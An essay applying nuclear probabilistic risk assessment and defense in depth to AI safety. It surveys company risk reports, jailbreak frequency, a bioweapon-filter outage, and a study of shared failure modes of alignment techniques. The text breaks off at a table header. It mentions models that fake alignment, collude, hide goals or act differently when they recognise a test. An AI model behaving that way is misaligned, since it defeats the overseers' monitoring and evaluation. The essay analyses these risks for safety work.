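Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how a particular plant compares with a limit on accidents. A core melt expected once in 10,000 years is too rare to measure by observing one reactor, so they calculate its frequency from the failure rates of the reactor's parts. In 1981, the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick reduced PRA to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences?

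### From a power cut to an accident frequency

Analysts start with a list of initiating events, the disturbances that could begin an accident, such as a burst pipe or a loss of outside electricity. For each one, they draw an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence.

Suppose a reactor loses outside electricity once every 20 years, or 0.05 times a year (the figures in this example are invented). The reactor shuts down, but its fuel stays hot, so pumps must keep water moving past it. A diesel generator can power the usual pumps. If the generator fails, a separate pump that runs on the reactor's own steam can move enough water by itself.

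To estimate how often the diesel fails, analysts draw a fault tree, which works backward from a failure to its possible causes. An "or" gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an "and" gate joins causes that must occur together. The diesel is unavailable if it does not start (probability 0.01), if mechanics have taken it apart for maintenance (0.01), or if someone has left its fuel valve shut (0.005). Probabilities this small can be added at an "or" gate with little error, so the diesel fails in about one in 40 emergencies (0.025). In this example, a similar tree gives 0.04 for the steam pump.

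| Path through the event tree | Calculation | Times per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel works | 0.05 × 0.975 | 0.04875 | Core stays cool |
| Diesel fails, steam pump works | 0.05 × 0.025 × 0.96 | 0.0012 | Core stays cool, narrowly |
| Both fail | 0.05 × 0.025 × 0.04 | 0.00005 | Core damage |

A power cut would therefore damage the core about once in 20,000 years, if the two systems fail independently. A full assessment repeats this calculation for every initiating event and adds up the results.

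The trees also show which combinations of failures are enough to cause an accident. Engineers call a combination a minimal cut set if every failure in it is needed to cause the accident. In the example, each minimal cut set contains two failures, such as a shut fuel valve and a broken steam pump. If both systems drew water from one tank, an empty tank would be a minimal cut set by itself. Analysts look for these single-failure sets first.

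Analysts take failure rates from records where they exist. Five failures in 500 test starts, for example, would give the diesel's failure rate of 0.01. For rare or new equipment, analysts use figures from similar machines in other industries, and for human mistakes they often rely on expert judgment.

The next step is to estimate the consequences. If the containment building fails in one of every ten core damage accidents, this sequence releases radioactive material once every 200,000 years on average. If such a release killed 100 people, the expected toll would be 100 × 0.000005, or 0.0005 deaths a year.

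Every input is uncertain, so the result should be a range. Analysts usually estimate it with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose each of the three numbers behind the core damage figure could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result is uncertain by a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7, in each direction. The accident would probably happen between once in 3,000 and once in 134,000 years. If all three inputs were off by a factor of three in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 27.

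### The Reactor Safety Study and its stated uncertainty

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the fault tree in the early 1960s to study how a Minuteman missile might launch by accident. A decade later, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the total risk from American reactors. His team of about 60 people found that a single fault tree for a whole plant became too large to manage, so they used event trees to divide the problem into sequences of events. In October 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over reactor licensing, published the final Reactor Safety Study, usually known by its document number, WASH-1400.

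Rasmussen's team analyzed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to a future fleet of 100 reactors. They estimated one core melt in about 20,000 years of reactor operation, the figure used in the invented example above. The team concluded that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden rupture of a very large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on.

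The Reactor Safety Study claimed that its estimates were quite precise, to within a factor of five for probabilities and a factor of four for consequences. Its executive summary compared the chance that a reactor accident would kill 1,000 people to the chance that a meteorite would.

After heavy criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, the NRC appointed a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In September 1978, the group reported that event trees and fault trees were sound methods and that the NRC should use them more. But it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it judged the error bounds to be "greatly understated". The data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and the study team had struggled to quantify common-cause failures and the behavior of operators during an accident.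 Lewis's group also complained that the study was so hard to follow that outsiders could barely check it. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable.

### Three Mile Island and after

About ten weeks later, on March 28, 1979, the main pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. Emergency pumps started, but workers had left the valves on their pipes shut, and the operators took eight minutes to notice. Meanwhile, a relief valve had stuck open and cooling water was escaping. The operators misread their instruments, believed the reactor had too much water, and cut back its emergency water supply. About half the core melted, though little radioactivity reached the public.

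The Three Mile Island accident involved shut valves, a stuck valve and a mistaken operator, all typical entries in a fault tree. It supported Rasmussen's ranking of the dangers, even though the plant was of a different design from the two his team had studied. It fit his probability estimates less well. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. At one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of one by that point was about 400 ÷ 20,000, or 2 percent. At the pessimistic end of the team's range, it was about 10 percent. One accident cannot establish a rate, but this one fits Lewis's view that the range was too narrow.

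A relief valve had also stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators recovered in time. The NRC later set up a program to learn from such near misses, which are far more common than accidents. Its analysts take a real incident, mark the failed parts on the plant's event tree, and calculate how likely core damage had become. In the example above, a power cut with the diesel out of action would leave a 4 percent chance of core damage.

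In 1988 the NRC asked every operator to search its own plant for severe-accident weaknesses, and most did so with a PRA. A 1990 NRC study of five plants used organized panels of experts where data were missing and published the spread of their opinions. In 1995, twenty years after WASH-1400, the commission adopted a policy of using PRA throughout its work. Its 1998 guidance treats a change to a plant as very small if it adds less than one core damage accident in a million years, but the operator must also show that the plant keeps its safety margins and layers of protection. The NRC calls this approach "risk-informed" because the calculated number is only one of the things it considers.

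### Proposals to use the method for AI

Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett brought these techniques to the attention of AI developers in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023). They reviewed ten techniques from other industries but gave no probability for any AI accident. Most of the techniques organize judgment rather than calculate a frequency. In bow tie analysis, for example, the analyst draws the causes of an unwanted event on the left and its consequences on the right, combining a fault tree and an event tree in one diagram.

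In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the method to general-purpose AI systems. Because a general-purpose model has no parts list like a reactor's pumps and valves, assessors work through a taxonomy of the system's aspects, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and the tools and access it has. They trace how each aspect could lead to harm in society, and also work backward from the harm to the system. They then assign each pathway a likelihood band and a severity band, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. A software tool combines the results into a report card.

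Assessors estimate the likelihoods in this scheme by judgment, and reference scales and written assumptions make those judgments easier to check. Bands suit such evidence better than exact figures, which would repeat the mistake Lewis criticized. But the procedure has no record comparable to the 500 test starts, so two careful teams could choose different bands for the same pathway and have no data with which to resolve the disagreement.

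Surveys of experts have the same weakness on a larger scale. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT project, surveyed 272 AI experts with the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates, see the group's answers and may then revise their own. The experts judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk each had at least a 10 percent probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years. At exactly 10 percent each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the 18 risks were independent, but only 10 percent if they all described the same catastrophe. Analysts use event trees partly to avoid this problem, because the sequences in a tree do not overlap and their probabilities can be added.

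### A model of AI-assisted cyberattack

SaferAI, the group that scored the company frameworks, and its co-authors have come closest to a working PRA for AI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), Steve Barrett, Malcolm Murray and colleagues present nine models, each for a different combination of attacker, target and type of attack. They divide an attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' methods, and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the harm from a successful attack.

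The inputs are a model's scores on two benchmarks. Cybench uses puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses flaws in real software for which companies paid rewards. A panel of human experts used the Delphi method to estimate what a given score would mean for a real attacker. Barrett and colleagues also had language models make estimates in the role of experts. A Monte Carlo simulation combines the scores and both sets of estimates into a distribution of results.

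The following example applies their chain of factors to ransomware attacks on small companies, using invented figures. An attacker must get into the network, spread through it, and then extort a payment.

| Factor | Without AI | With a model at a given benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of getting in | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Chance of spreading, once in | 0.40 | 0.50 |
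| Chance of extorting a payment, after spreading | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Loss per successful attack | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $20 million | $56 million |

Without AI, 1,000 attempts a year succeed 4 percent of the time (0.20 × 0.40 × 0.50), resulting in 40 successful attacks and $20 million in losses. With AI, 1,800 attempts succeed 6.25 percent of the time, resulting in about 112 attacks and $56 million in losses. Losses are 2.8 times as high, although no single factor has risen by more than half. Defenders can also use the breakdown to decide where to intervene. For example, halving the chance that an intruder spreads through the network would halve the losses, regardless of how AI affects the other factors.

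The range widens as it does for the reactor. If the estimated increases in the number of groups, in attempts and in the success rate could each be off by a factor of 1.5, and the errors are independent, the total increase is probably between 1.4 and 5.7 times. The estimate is still useful because even the low end is an increase.

Cybercrime is a sensible place to begin because ransomware attacks are frequent, so estimates of the risk without AI can draw on police reports, insurance claims and company surveys. Estimates of the risk with AI depend on a guess about how the ability to solve a competition puzzle translates into the ability to rob a company. Using language models to simulate experts does not make that guess much more reliable. The models learn from overlapping text, so agreement among ten of them may be little more informative than one model's opinion. And once a model solves every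 task in a benchmark, its score can no longer reflect further increases in danger.

### What company frameworks take from the method

Company frameworks use some of the steps of a PRA but don't calculate probabilities. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined the early 2025 versions of Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's, Meta's and xAI's frameworks, and OpenAI's from December 2023. They found that none made any provision for assigning probabilities. Their essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, but the views in it are their own, not MIRI's. Joe Rogero also worked with Wisakanto on the adapted method, so he has a stake in this approach.

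Google DeepMind's way of setting capability thresholds looks most like a fault tree. The "minimal set of capabilities" that a model would need to cause a severe harm is close to a minimal cut set, except that a fault tree normally has many minimal cut sets, and an analyst has to find them all. Collman and colleagues make the same point without using the term. Hands-on knowledge of biology, a strong ability to learn new skills, or being good at planning and delegating might each be enough for developing a pathogen. A developer that watched for only one of these could miss the other two.

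Collman and colleagues credit Google DeepMind with one step toward estimating risk, because the company intended to assess the likelihood of dangerous capabilities before and during training where appropriate. However, its framework gives no figure.

xAI did set a number in the framework it published in August 2025. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 forbidden questions in tests on topics such as biological weapons. This is a failure rate for one safeguard, like the 0.025 for the diesel. Like a capability threshold, it becomes a risk only when someone adds an estimate of the attackers and the harm.

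### Numbers and words in Anthropic's Risk Reports

When Anthropic rewrote its policy on February 24, 2026, it announced Risk Reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) requires only an analysis of the risk that remains after safeguards, an overall assessment, and an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risk, and does not require a probability.

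The first report came out the same month. In it, Anthropic gives its conclusions in words and some of its evidence in numbers.

| Danger | Overall risk | Examples of figures |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model | "Very low but not negligible" | Automatic monitors check at least 10% of most users' prompts in the internal coding tool |
| Automated research | "Very low" | Score of 0.613 on a set of research tasks; 0 of 16 surveyed staff thought the model could soon replace a junior researcher |
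| Known chemical and biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" | Test plans scored 2.53 times as high with a model's help |
| New chemical and biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | None in the report's summary |

For automated research, Anthropic concedes that its staff "do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, scored 0.613 on the test. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out a model equal to a junior researcher, so the test did not rule this out, and the verdict of "very low" relied on other evidence, including the staff survey. METR, an outside reviewer, agreed with the sabotage verdict in March but in May found the automated-research verdict inadequately supported.

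The weapons figure, 2.53, is the ratio of average scores in a trial in which people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63 percent. The ratio is below Anthropic's threshold for concern, 2.8, but the 63 percent has a margin of 13 points either way. That gives a range from 2.0 (50 ÷ 25) to about 3.0 (76 ÷ 25), even before allowing for error in the 25 percent, so the model could be on either side of the threshold. Anthropic acted cautiously and applied its stronger safeguards to Opus 4 and later models of similar ability.

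Anthropic also defined how bad sabotage would have to be to count as a priority, giving the example of an act that raises the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least 50 percent. This is a relative increase, and the company does not state the starting likelihood, so it could mean a rise from 10 to 15 percent or from 0.001 to 0.0015 percent.

One number in the report resembles an engineer's failure rate. It measures how often universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's safeguards, are available. In 2025 Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known one would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. At one day in five, the safeguard would be too unreliable for SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. By February 2026 the company knew of no such jailbreak in more than six months, although it had been slower than it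 hoped to fix those that outside testers found through its bug bounty and other exercises. It concluded that public universal jailbreaks were "rare" but didn't give a new figure, although evidence for a better one was becoming available.

Anthropic also expected outages of its filters to be rare, but its filters against biological weapons had a large gap when the report appeared. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers the company's August disclosure that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, so the general public was not exposed to an unfiltered model. The gap is comparable to the shut valves at Three Mile Island, where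 a protection also existed on paper but was out of service. A nuclear analyst would count those eleven months in the filters' failure rate.

In the August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers cannot tell from these labels whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. The labels may also have been too coarse to show earlier changes. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called the risk from the models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic used nearly the same phrase for the more capable Opus 4.6. Such labels are more informative when they are defined. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for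 instance, uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10 percent.

The August report does contain a formula for misalignment. Anthropic multiplies the chance that a kind of misalignment exists, the harm it would do if nothing stopped it, and the chance that safeguards fail to stop it. The company then rates the factors:

| Kind of misalignment | Exists | Harm if nothing stops it | Safeguards fail |
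|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, present in most situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, appears only in certain situations | Low (combined with harm) | Low (combined with existence) | Low |

This has the structure of an event tree, and critics can see which claim to dispute. But readers can't calculate an overall probability from words like "high" and "low". The ratings in the top row are "high", "low" and "low". If "high" means a probability close to one, the three multiply to about one in 100 when "low" means one in 10, and about one in a million when it means one in 1,000. Both readings are consistent with the text, although the resulting risks differ by a factor of 10,000.

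Anthropic adds terms for deliberately planted misalignment and for unforeseen routes to catastrophe, and rates both low. The rating for unforeseen routes depends largely on how hard the company tried to think of them. Nuclear analysts have a similar difficulty, since they cannot prove that an event tree is complete, but they can compare their trees with decades of incidents.

### Missing data, adversaries and changing models

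The usual objection to a PRA for AI is that there is no failure record from which to estimate accident rates. If an accident has not happened in n years, the standard 95 percent upper bound on its yearly rate is about 3/n. Three years of frontier AI without a catastrophe would therefore rule out only rates above about one a year. Showing by observation alone that the rate is no higher than one in a million years would take about three million years without a catastrophe.

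Supporters of the method reply that early nuclear analysts had no record of core melts in large power reactors either. Rasmussen's team dealt with this by breaking the accident down into smaller failures that had happened many times. This approach works for AI only where there are records of the smaller failures too. Developers can measure how often filters miss a harmful request, how long they take to fix a jailbreak, what share of traffic their monitors cover and how long a safeguard has been out of service. They have very little data on how many people want to build a biological weapon, and nobody knows how to measure the chance that a model hides its goals. A calculation that reflected these differences would have narrow ranges for the safeguards and very wide ones for the rest.

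Adversaries create a different problem because they do not fail at random. If a filter misses one in 100 disguised requests, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once, and someone who learns from each refusal will do better. Attackers can also wait. If a public jailbreak were available on one day in ten at random, an attacker with 90 days would almost certainly get a chance to use it, though sustained help over weeks would be harder to get. This fits the NRC's decision to leave sabotage out of its goals. The SaferAI models explicitly include the number of attackers and attempts, which helps where criminals have a long track record, but terrorists have used biological weapons too rarely to provide one.

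Models also change faster than analysts can study them. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of AI help with biology and found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Its February 2026 report used the previous year's weapons-planning results for Claude Opus 4 because the company had not repeated the trial with Opus 4.6. When a reactor pump wears out, the operator can update one branch of the tree, but a new model may change every probability, including the probability that the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

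These objections apply more to a single figure for the risk of catastrophe than to the method. An AI developer could draw the trees, put measured failure rates on its safeguards and label the probabilities on the remaining branches as judgments. It could also study near misses, as the NRC does. For example, Anthropic could estimate how likely it was that one of the 50,000 contractors would seek and obtain dangerous help during the eleven-month filter gap. The estimate would be rough, but it would concern actual users, their traffic and a safeguard that had failed.

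### The demand that companies publish their estimates

Collman and colleagues argue that a company that keeps building more powerful models must already believe the risk is acceptable, and should therefore state the probabilities behind that belief. They ask for estimates of the total risk, the reliability of the safeguards, and the rates at which tests miss a danger or raise a false alarm, as well as how much remaining risk the company would accept. They also want the company to explain how it arrived at each number. A framework should set up a process that produces these numbers, but it would not need to contain them, as they may change often.

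Collman and colleagues want companies' risk totals to include even dangers that nobody has identified. In 2025 Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that a company should still include a danger it understands poorly, and give a wider range in its estimate. A company could reasonably leave a danger out if it had grounds to put the risk below a stated percentage. They think honest totals would be so high that companies have a strong incentive not to calculate them.

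That last claim is a prediction about numbers no one has produced, and it reflects a belief that superhuman AI would most likely end in disaster. The demand for a published number does not depend on this belief, since a company that considers the risk tiny could publish a tiny number and defend it. The more practical worry is that a company would choose whatever figure suited its plans and readers would trust it because it looked scientific. The comparison with meteorites in WASH-1400 had roughly that effect.

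Collman and colleagues expect critics to dispute any number a company gives, and they see this as the reason to publish one. They would also accept disclosure in closed sessions, as long as the auditors and regulators present had the skill to spot errors and the power to stop the work. WASH-1400 supports their case for disclosing numbers. Because Rasmussen's team published its trees, failure rates and factor of five, Lewis's group could show within three years that the factor was too small. No reviewer could show that "very low but not negligible" was wrong, because almost any course of events would be consistent with it.

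## Defense in depth: layers of protection that fail independently

An engineer who calculates that a system is too risky can improve its existing protection or add another layer behind it, an approach called defense in depth. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner et al., 2016) gives the example of a ship, which is less likely to lose all power with four reasonably reliable engines than with one, however much work goes into that one. Using different types of engine reduces the risk further because they are less likely to share a fault. How much safety an extra layer adds depends on whether it fails independently of the others.

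### From trenches to reactors and computers

Armies have long used several defensive lines to slow an enemy. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in Depth*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, traces the term to the First World War, when the French and German armies built deep networks of trenches and strong points to stop an enemy from breaking through the front.

During the Second World War, the people responsible for safety at the plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, borrowed this military language. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, and backup cooling and power. They also had a "last ditch" device, a third means of shutdown that would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators. The earliest use of "defense in depth" that Wellock reports is from 1958, in a description of plutonium extraction at Hanford. In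 1965, Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied the term to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

The nuclear industry has used the term loosely too. In a history published by the NRC, Drouin and colleagues concede that the agency's documents have defined it inconsistently because each author adapted it to the purpose at hand. Some agencies count two layers, prevention and mitigation, while others count five. But independence is part of the official American definition. The NRC's glossary entry *Defense in depth* specifies "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense".

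The term moved into computer security around 2000, when the US military's Joint Staff issued a brochure on protecting its networks. The brochure compares a network to a medieval castle, to which builders added ditches, towers and a second wall as threats changed. An attacker who breaks through one barrier meets another, until the attack ends. The Joint Staff also warned that using the same method on successive barriers may not stop a variety of attacks, so the strengths of one safeguard should make up for the weaknesses of another. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, later published almost the same description of successive barriers but left out the warning.

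Layers of security often depend on each other by design. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that the physical barriers around nuclear material are not independent, because they all detect or delay an intruder and need someone to respond. If the guards never arrive, another fence only delays the theft. An AI developer has the same problem if several of its monitoring systems send alerts to one team that is too busy to read them.

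### The five levels of protection at a nuclear plant

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published the fullest account of defense in depth for reactors, *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), usually known by its series number, INSAG-10. INSAG is a group of experts who advise the agency's director general. The report divides a plant's protection into five levels, each of which takes effect if the one before it fails.

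| Level | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and equipment failures | Parts built to withstand much more than normal conditions |
| 2 | Detect and correct abnormal operation | A relief valve that opens before pressure reaches the emergency limit |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Emergency cooling after a coolant pipe breaks |
| 4 | Control more severe accidents and limit any release | Filtered vents that lower the pressure in the containment building |
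| 5 | Protect the public after a large release | Evacuation, sheltering and controls on food |

The levels are separate from the physical barriers that hold radioactive material in, which in a typical water-cooled reactor are the solid fuel, its metal cladding, the sealed cooling system and the containment building. The first four levels protect these barriers and limit any release, and the fifth protects people if the barriers fail. The IAEA still uses this scheme. Its *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) updates a method for checking how completely a plant covers the five levels, and its *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) extends INSAG-10 to small modular reactors.

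A failure at one level should not weaken the next, and the advisory group calls the independence of the levels "a key element" in achieving this. The group distinguishes two kinds of shared failure. A fire or flood can damage several machines at once, so designers put backups in separate places and shield them. An error in design, manufacturing or maintenance can affect every copy of a machine, so designers use different types of equipment for the same job. Two identical pumps at opposite ends of a plant might survive a fire but still have the same faulty part.

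People can also defeat several levels at once. The IAEA advisers were especially concerned about operators taking a wrong action rather than forgetting a required one, because a single mistaken belief can lead an operator to disable several protections. They cited Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as examples.

Independent layers are not always possible. For example, designers may have no separate layer that could cope with the sudden rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. In such cases, the advisers recommend extra precautions against the failure itself, such as better materials, wider safety margins and regular inspections.

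### How a shared cause changes the numbers

Suppose a plant has three layers of protection, and each fails once in 100 emergencies. If the layers are independent, all three fail together once in a million emergencies (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a common cause, such as a flood, that disables all three. This cause occurs once in 1,000 emergencies (0.01 × 0.1), so total failure is about a thousand times more likely than if the layers were independent. Engineers who test each layer separately would still find that it fails only once in 100 emergencies.

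The table below shows what the plant's owner could gain from various improvements.

| Arrangement | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three layers, a tenth of failures shared | About 1 in 1,000 |
| A fourth layer with the same shared weakness | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Three layers, each ten times as reliable, a tenth of failures shared | About 1 in 10,000 |
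| Three original layers, a hundredth of failures shared | About 1 in 10,000 |

A fourth layer with the same weakness adds almost no protection. Reducing the share of failures that the layers have in common from a tenth to a hundredth helps as much as making every layer ten times as reliable, and it may be much cheaper if it only requires moving a generator uphill.

Independence also makes a safety claim easier to test. The IAEA advisers note that when a plant has several independent levels, each component can have a moderate failure rate, which engineers can observe. By the same 3/n bound that applies to years without an accident, it takes about 300 successful tests to support a failure rate of one in 100. Three independent layers with that rate would all fail together about one time in a million. Testing the three layers would take about 900 tests, compared with about three million for a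 single layer that had to reach one in a million alone.

But those 900 tests support the one-in-a-million figure only if the layers are independent, and testing one layer at a time cannot show that. A team could instead test all three layers together. About 3,000 trials without a total failure would support a weaker claim, a failure rate of one in 1,000, even if the layers shared a weakness.

### Fukushima

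On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and the emergency diesel generators started within about a minute. Up to this point, the plant's protections worked as designed.

The tsunami reached the Fukushima Daiichi plant about 41 minutes after the earthquake. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes how water damaged generators, batteries, pumps and electrical panels. Five of the six units lost their main power within five minutes, and three of them also lost battery power soon after. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 later melted. In the IAEA's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*, an agency official describes the tsunami as "bypassing several safety layers".

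The generators and batteries were separate protections against a power cut, but a flood could reach both. Multiplying their individual failure rates would have greatly underestimated the chance of losing both. More reliable generators would not have helped, because the risk depended mainly on how often the sea would rise high enough to flood them.

One generator at Unit 6 survived because it was air-cooled and above the flood level. It kept powering that unit, and by the next morning workers had connected it to Unit 5 as well. This is good evidence for separation and diversity, though both units were easier to keep safe because they were already shut down for inspection.

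The disaster also damaged the fourth and fifth levels of defense. The procedures for severe accidents assumed that operators could read their instruments, and they did not cover a complete loss of power. Staff worked by flashlight and used car batteries to power essential equipment. An emergency center about five kilometers away was supposed to coordinate the response, but damaged roads and traffic kept many of its staff from reaching it. Nearly all its communication lines failed, and rising radiation forced the people there to leave on March 14.

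At Unit 1, the loss of power also shut down a backup cooling system, because its control logic, which was meant to be fail-safe, closed the valves. The operators had no working indicators and at first assumed the system was still running.

The IAEA concluded that defense in depth "remains valid" but that plants need more independence, redundancy and diversity at every level. This conclusion suited an industry that relies on the concept, but the surviving generator supports it.

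### Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to AI

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed a way for AI developers to choose their layers of protection. Its first example is a near-disaster from 1961, when an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. The breakup and the fall defeated three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, and a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion.

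Ee and colleagues take the principles of independence, diversity and redundancy from nuclear safety, but they doubt that AI developers can copy its specific measures. Reactors come in fairly few designs, their accidents tend to follow known paths, and operators can usually make a reactor safer by shutting it down. Engineers can also estimate how often a pump will wear out, but a software fault is part of the design, so installing a second copy of the faulty program helps little.

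Ee and colleagues consider cybersecurity a closer match because its systems change quickly and attackers look for weaknesses. Defenders must handle about 20,000 newly disclosed flaws in common software each year. Ee and colleagues adapt three methods from this field for AI developers to use together.

With the functional method, a developer lists the activities every organization needs, such as governance and protection against insiders, and the outcome each should achieve. The developer can start from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Ee and colleagues want NIST or an industry body to add a detailed catalog of safeguards, like NIST's cybersecurity catalog, which has about 1,000 entries in 20 groups. The functional method covers general protections that may work even against unknown threats, but it helps little in deciding which matter most.

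The lifecycle method assigns safety work to each stage of a model's development and use. It encourages developers to deal with problems early, such as when choosing training data, instead of testing for them just before release. But it can miss activities that don't belong to any one stage.

With the threat-based method, a developer compiles a catalog of the techniques attackers use and matches defenses to them. Ee and colleagues want the catalog to include both attacks on the model and attacks that use the model against the outside world. The method doesn't cover accidents in which nobody intends harm.

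To demonstrate the first two methods, Ee and colleagues applied them to the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House in July 2023. They found gaps in risk governance, in pre-release reviews that depend on risk assessment results, and in post-release monitoring and incident response. Company frameworks have since filled some of these gaps, at least on paper.

This kind of analysis can reveal a missing layer, but not whether the existing layers share a weakness. Ee and colleagues recommend several independent measures for the most important categories of safety work, but a company could still fill every category on its list with safeguards that all depend on the same login system, small team or underlying model.

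### Layers in AI developers' documents

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of stronger protections for more dangerous models. As Ee and colleagues explain, Anthropic modeled its levels on the biosafety levels for handling pathogens. Its 2025 policy required a series of defensive layers against misuse, each designed to catch attempts that got past the earlier ones. A later layer can catch those attempts only if it has different weaknesses, so the requirement implies some independence between layers, but it did not include a way to measure that independence.

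Anthropic has estimated how often the layers fail together by predicting how often a universal jailbreak would be publicly available. Such a jailbreak is a common-cause failure, because it may defeat both the model's training to refuse and the filters that check its answers. This estimate is more useful than separate scores for each layer, because it includes any weakness the layers share.

During the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, the main protections were contractor vetting and the model's own training. The IAEA advisers write that having several elements of defense does not justify continuing to run a nuclear plant when one is absent. Anthropic did not choose to run without its filters, but a reactor operator who discovered such a gap would normally have to restore the missing protection or shut down.

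*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reports that OpenAI lists defense in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans for preventing misuse. Google has also described its security framework as "a defense-in-depth approach". That description and OpenAI's 2026 description of four layers of protection both indicate multiple layers, but neither establishes whether the layers fail independently.

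The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "defense in depth" to mean combining safeguards that are each imperfect. The 2025 edition concluded that no current method could reliably prevent even plainly unsafe outputs. That is a good reason to use several methods, but they may not fail independently. For example, a disguised request might get past both a model and a filter that is itself a language model, especially if both were trained on similar text.

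### Whether alignment techniques share failure modes

Leonard Dung of Ruhr University Bochum and Florian Mai of the University of Bonn studied which AI safety techniques would fail under the same conditions. In October 2025, they knew of no earlier study devoted to this question. They illustrate its importance with ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together one time in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, they still all fail one time in ten, which is worse than a single technique that fails one time in 100. Even if only a tenth of each technique's failures come from a cause that all ten share, the ten together are no better than that single technique.

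Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for alignment, the attempt to make an AI system behave as people intend. They considered seven conditions, or failure modes, in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety:

- Developers are unwilling to accept the extra cost or lower performance of a safer system.
- AI abilities advance very far or in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
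- Models collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behavior in general.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- Good behavior in training does not carry over safely to new situations.

Dung and Mai judged each of the 49 combinations by argument, drawing on published research, and did no experiments. They conclude, for example, that reinforcement learning from human feedback would fail for models far beyond human ability, because it depends on people rating a model's answers, and the raters could no longer tell whether an answer was true. They don't consider the method vulnerable to collusion, because no second model takes part in the rating.

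| Technique | How it works | Failure modes, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
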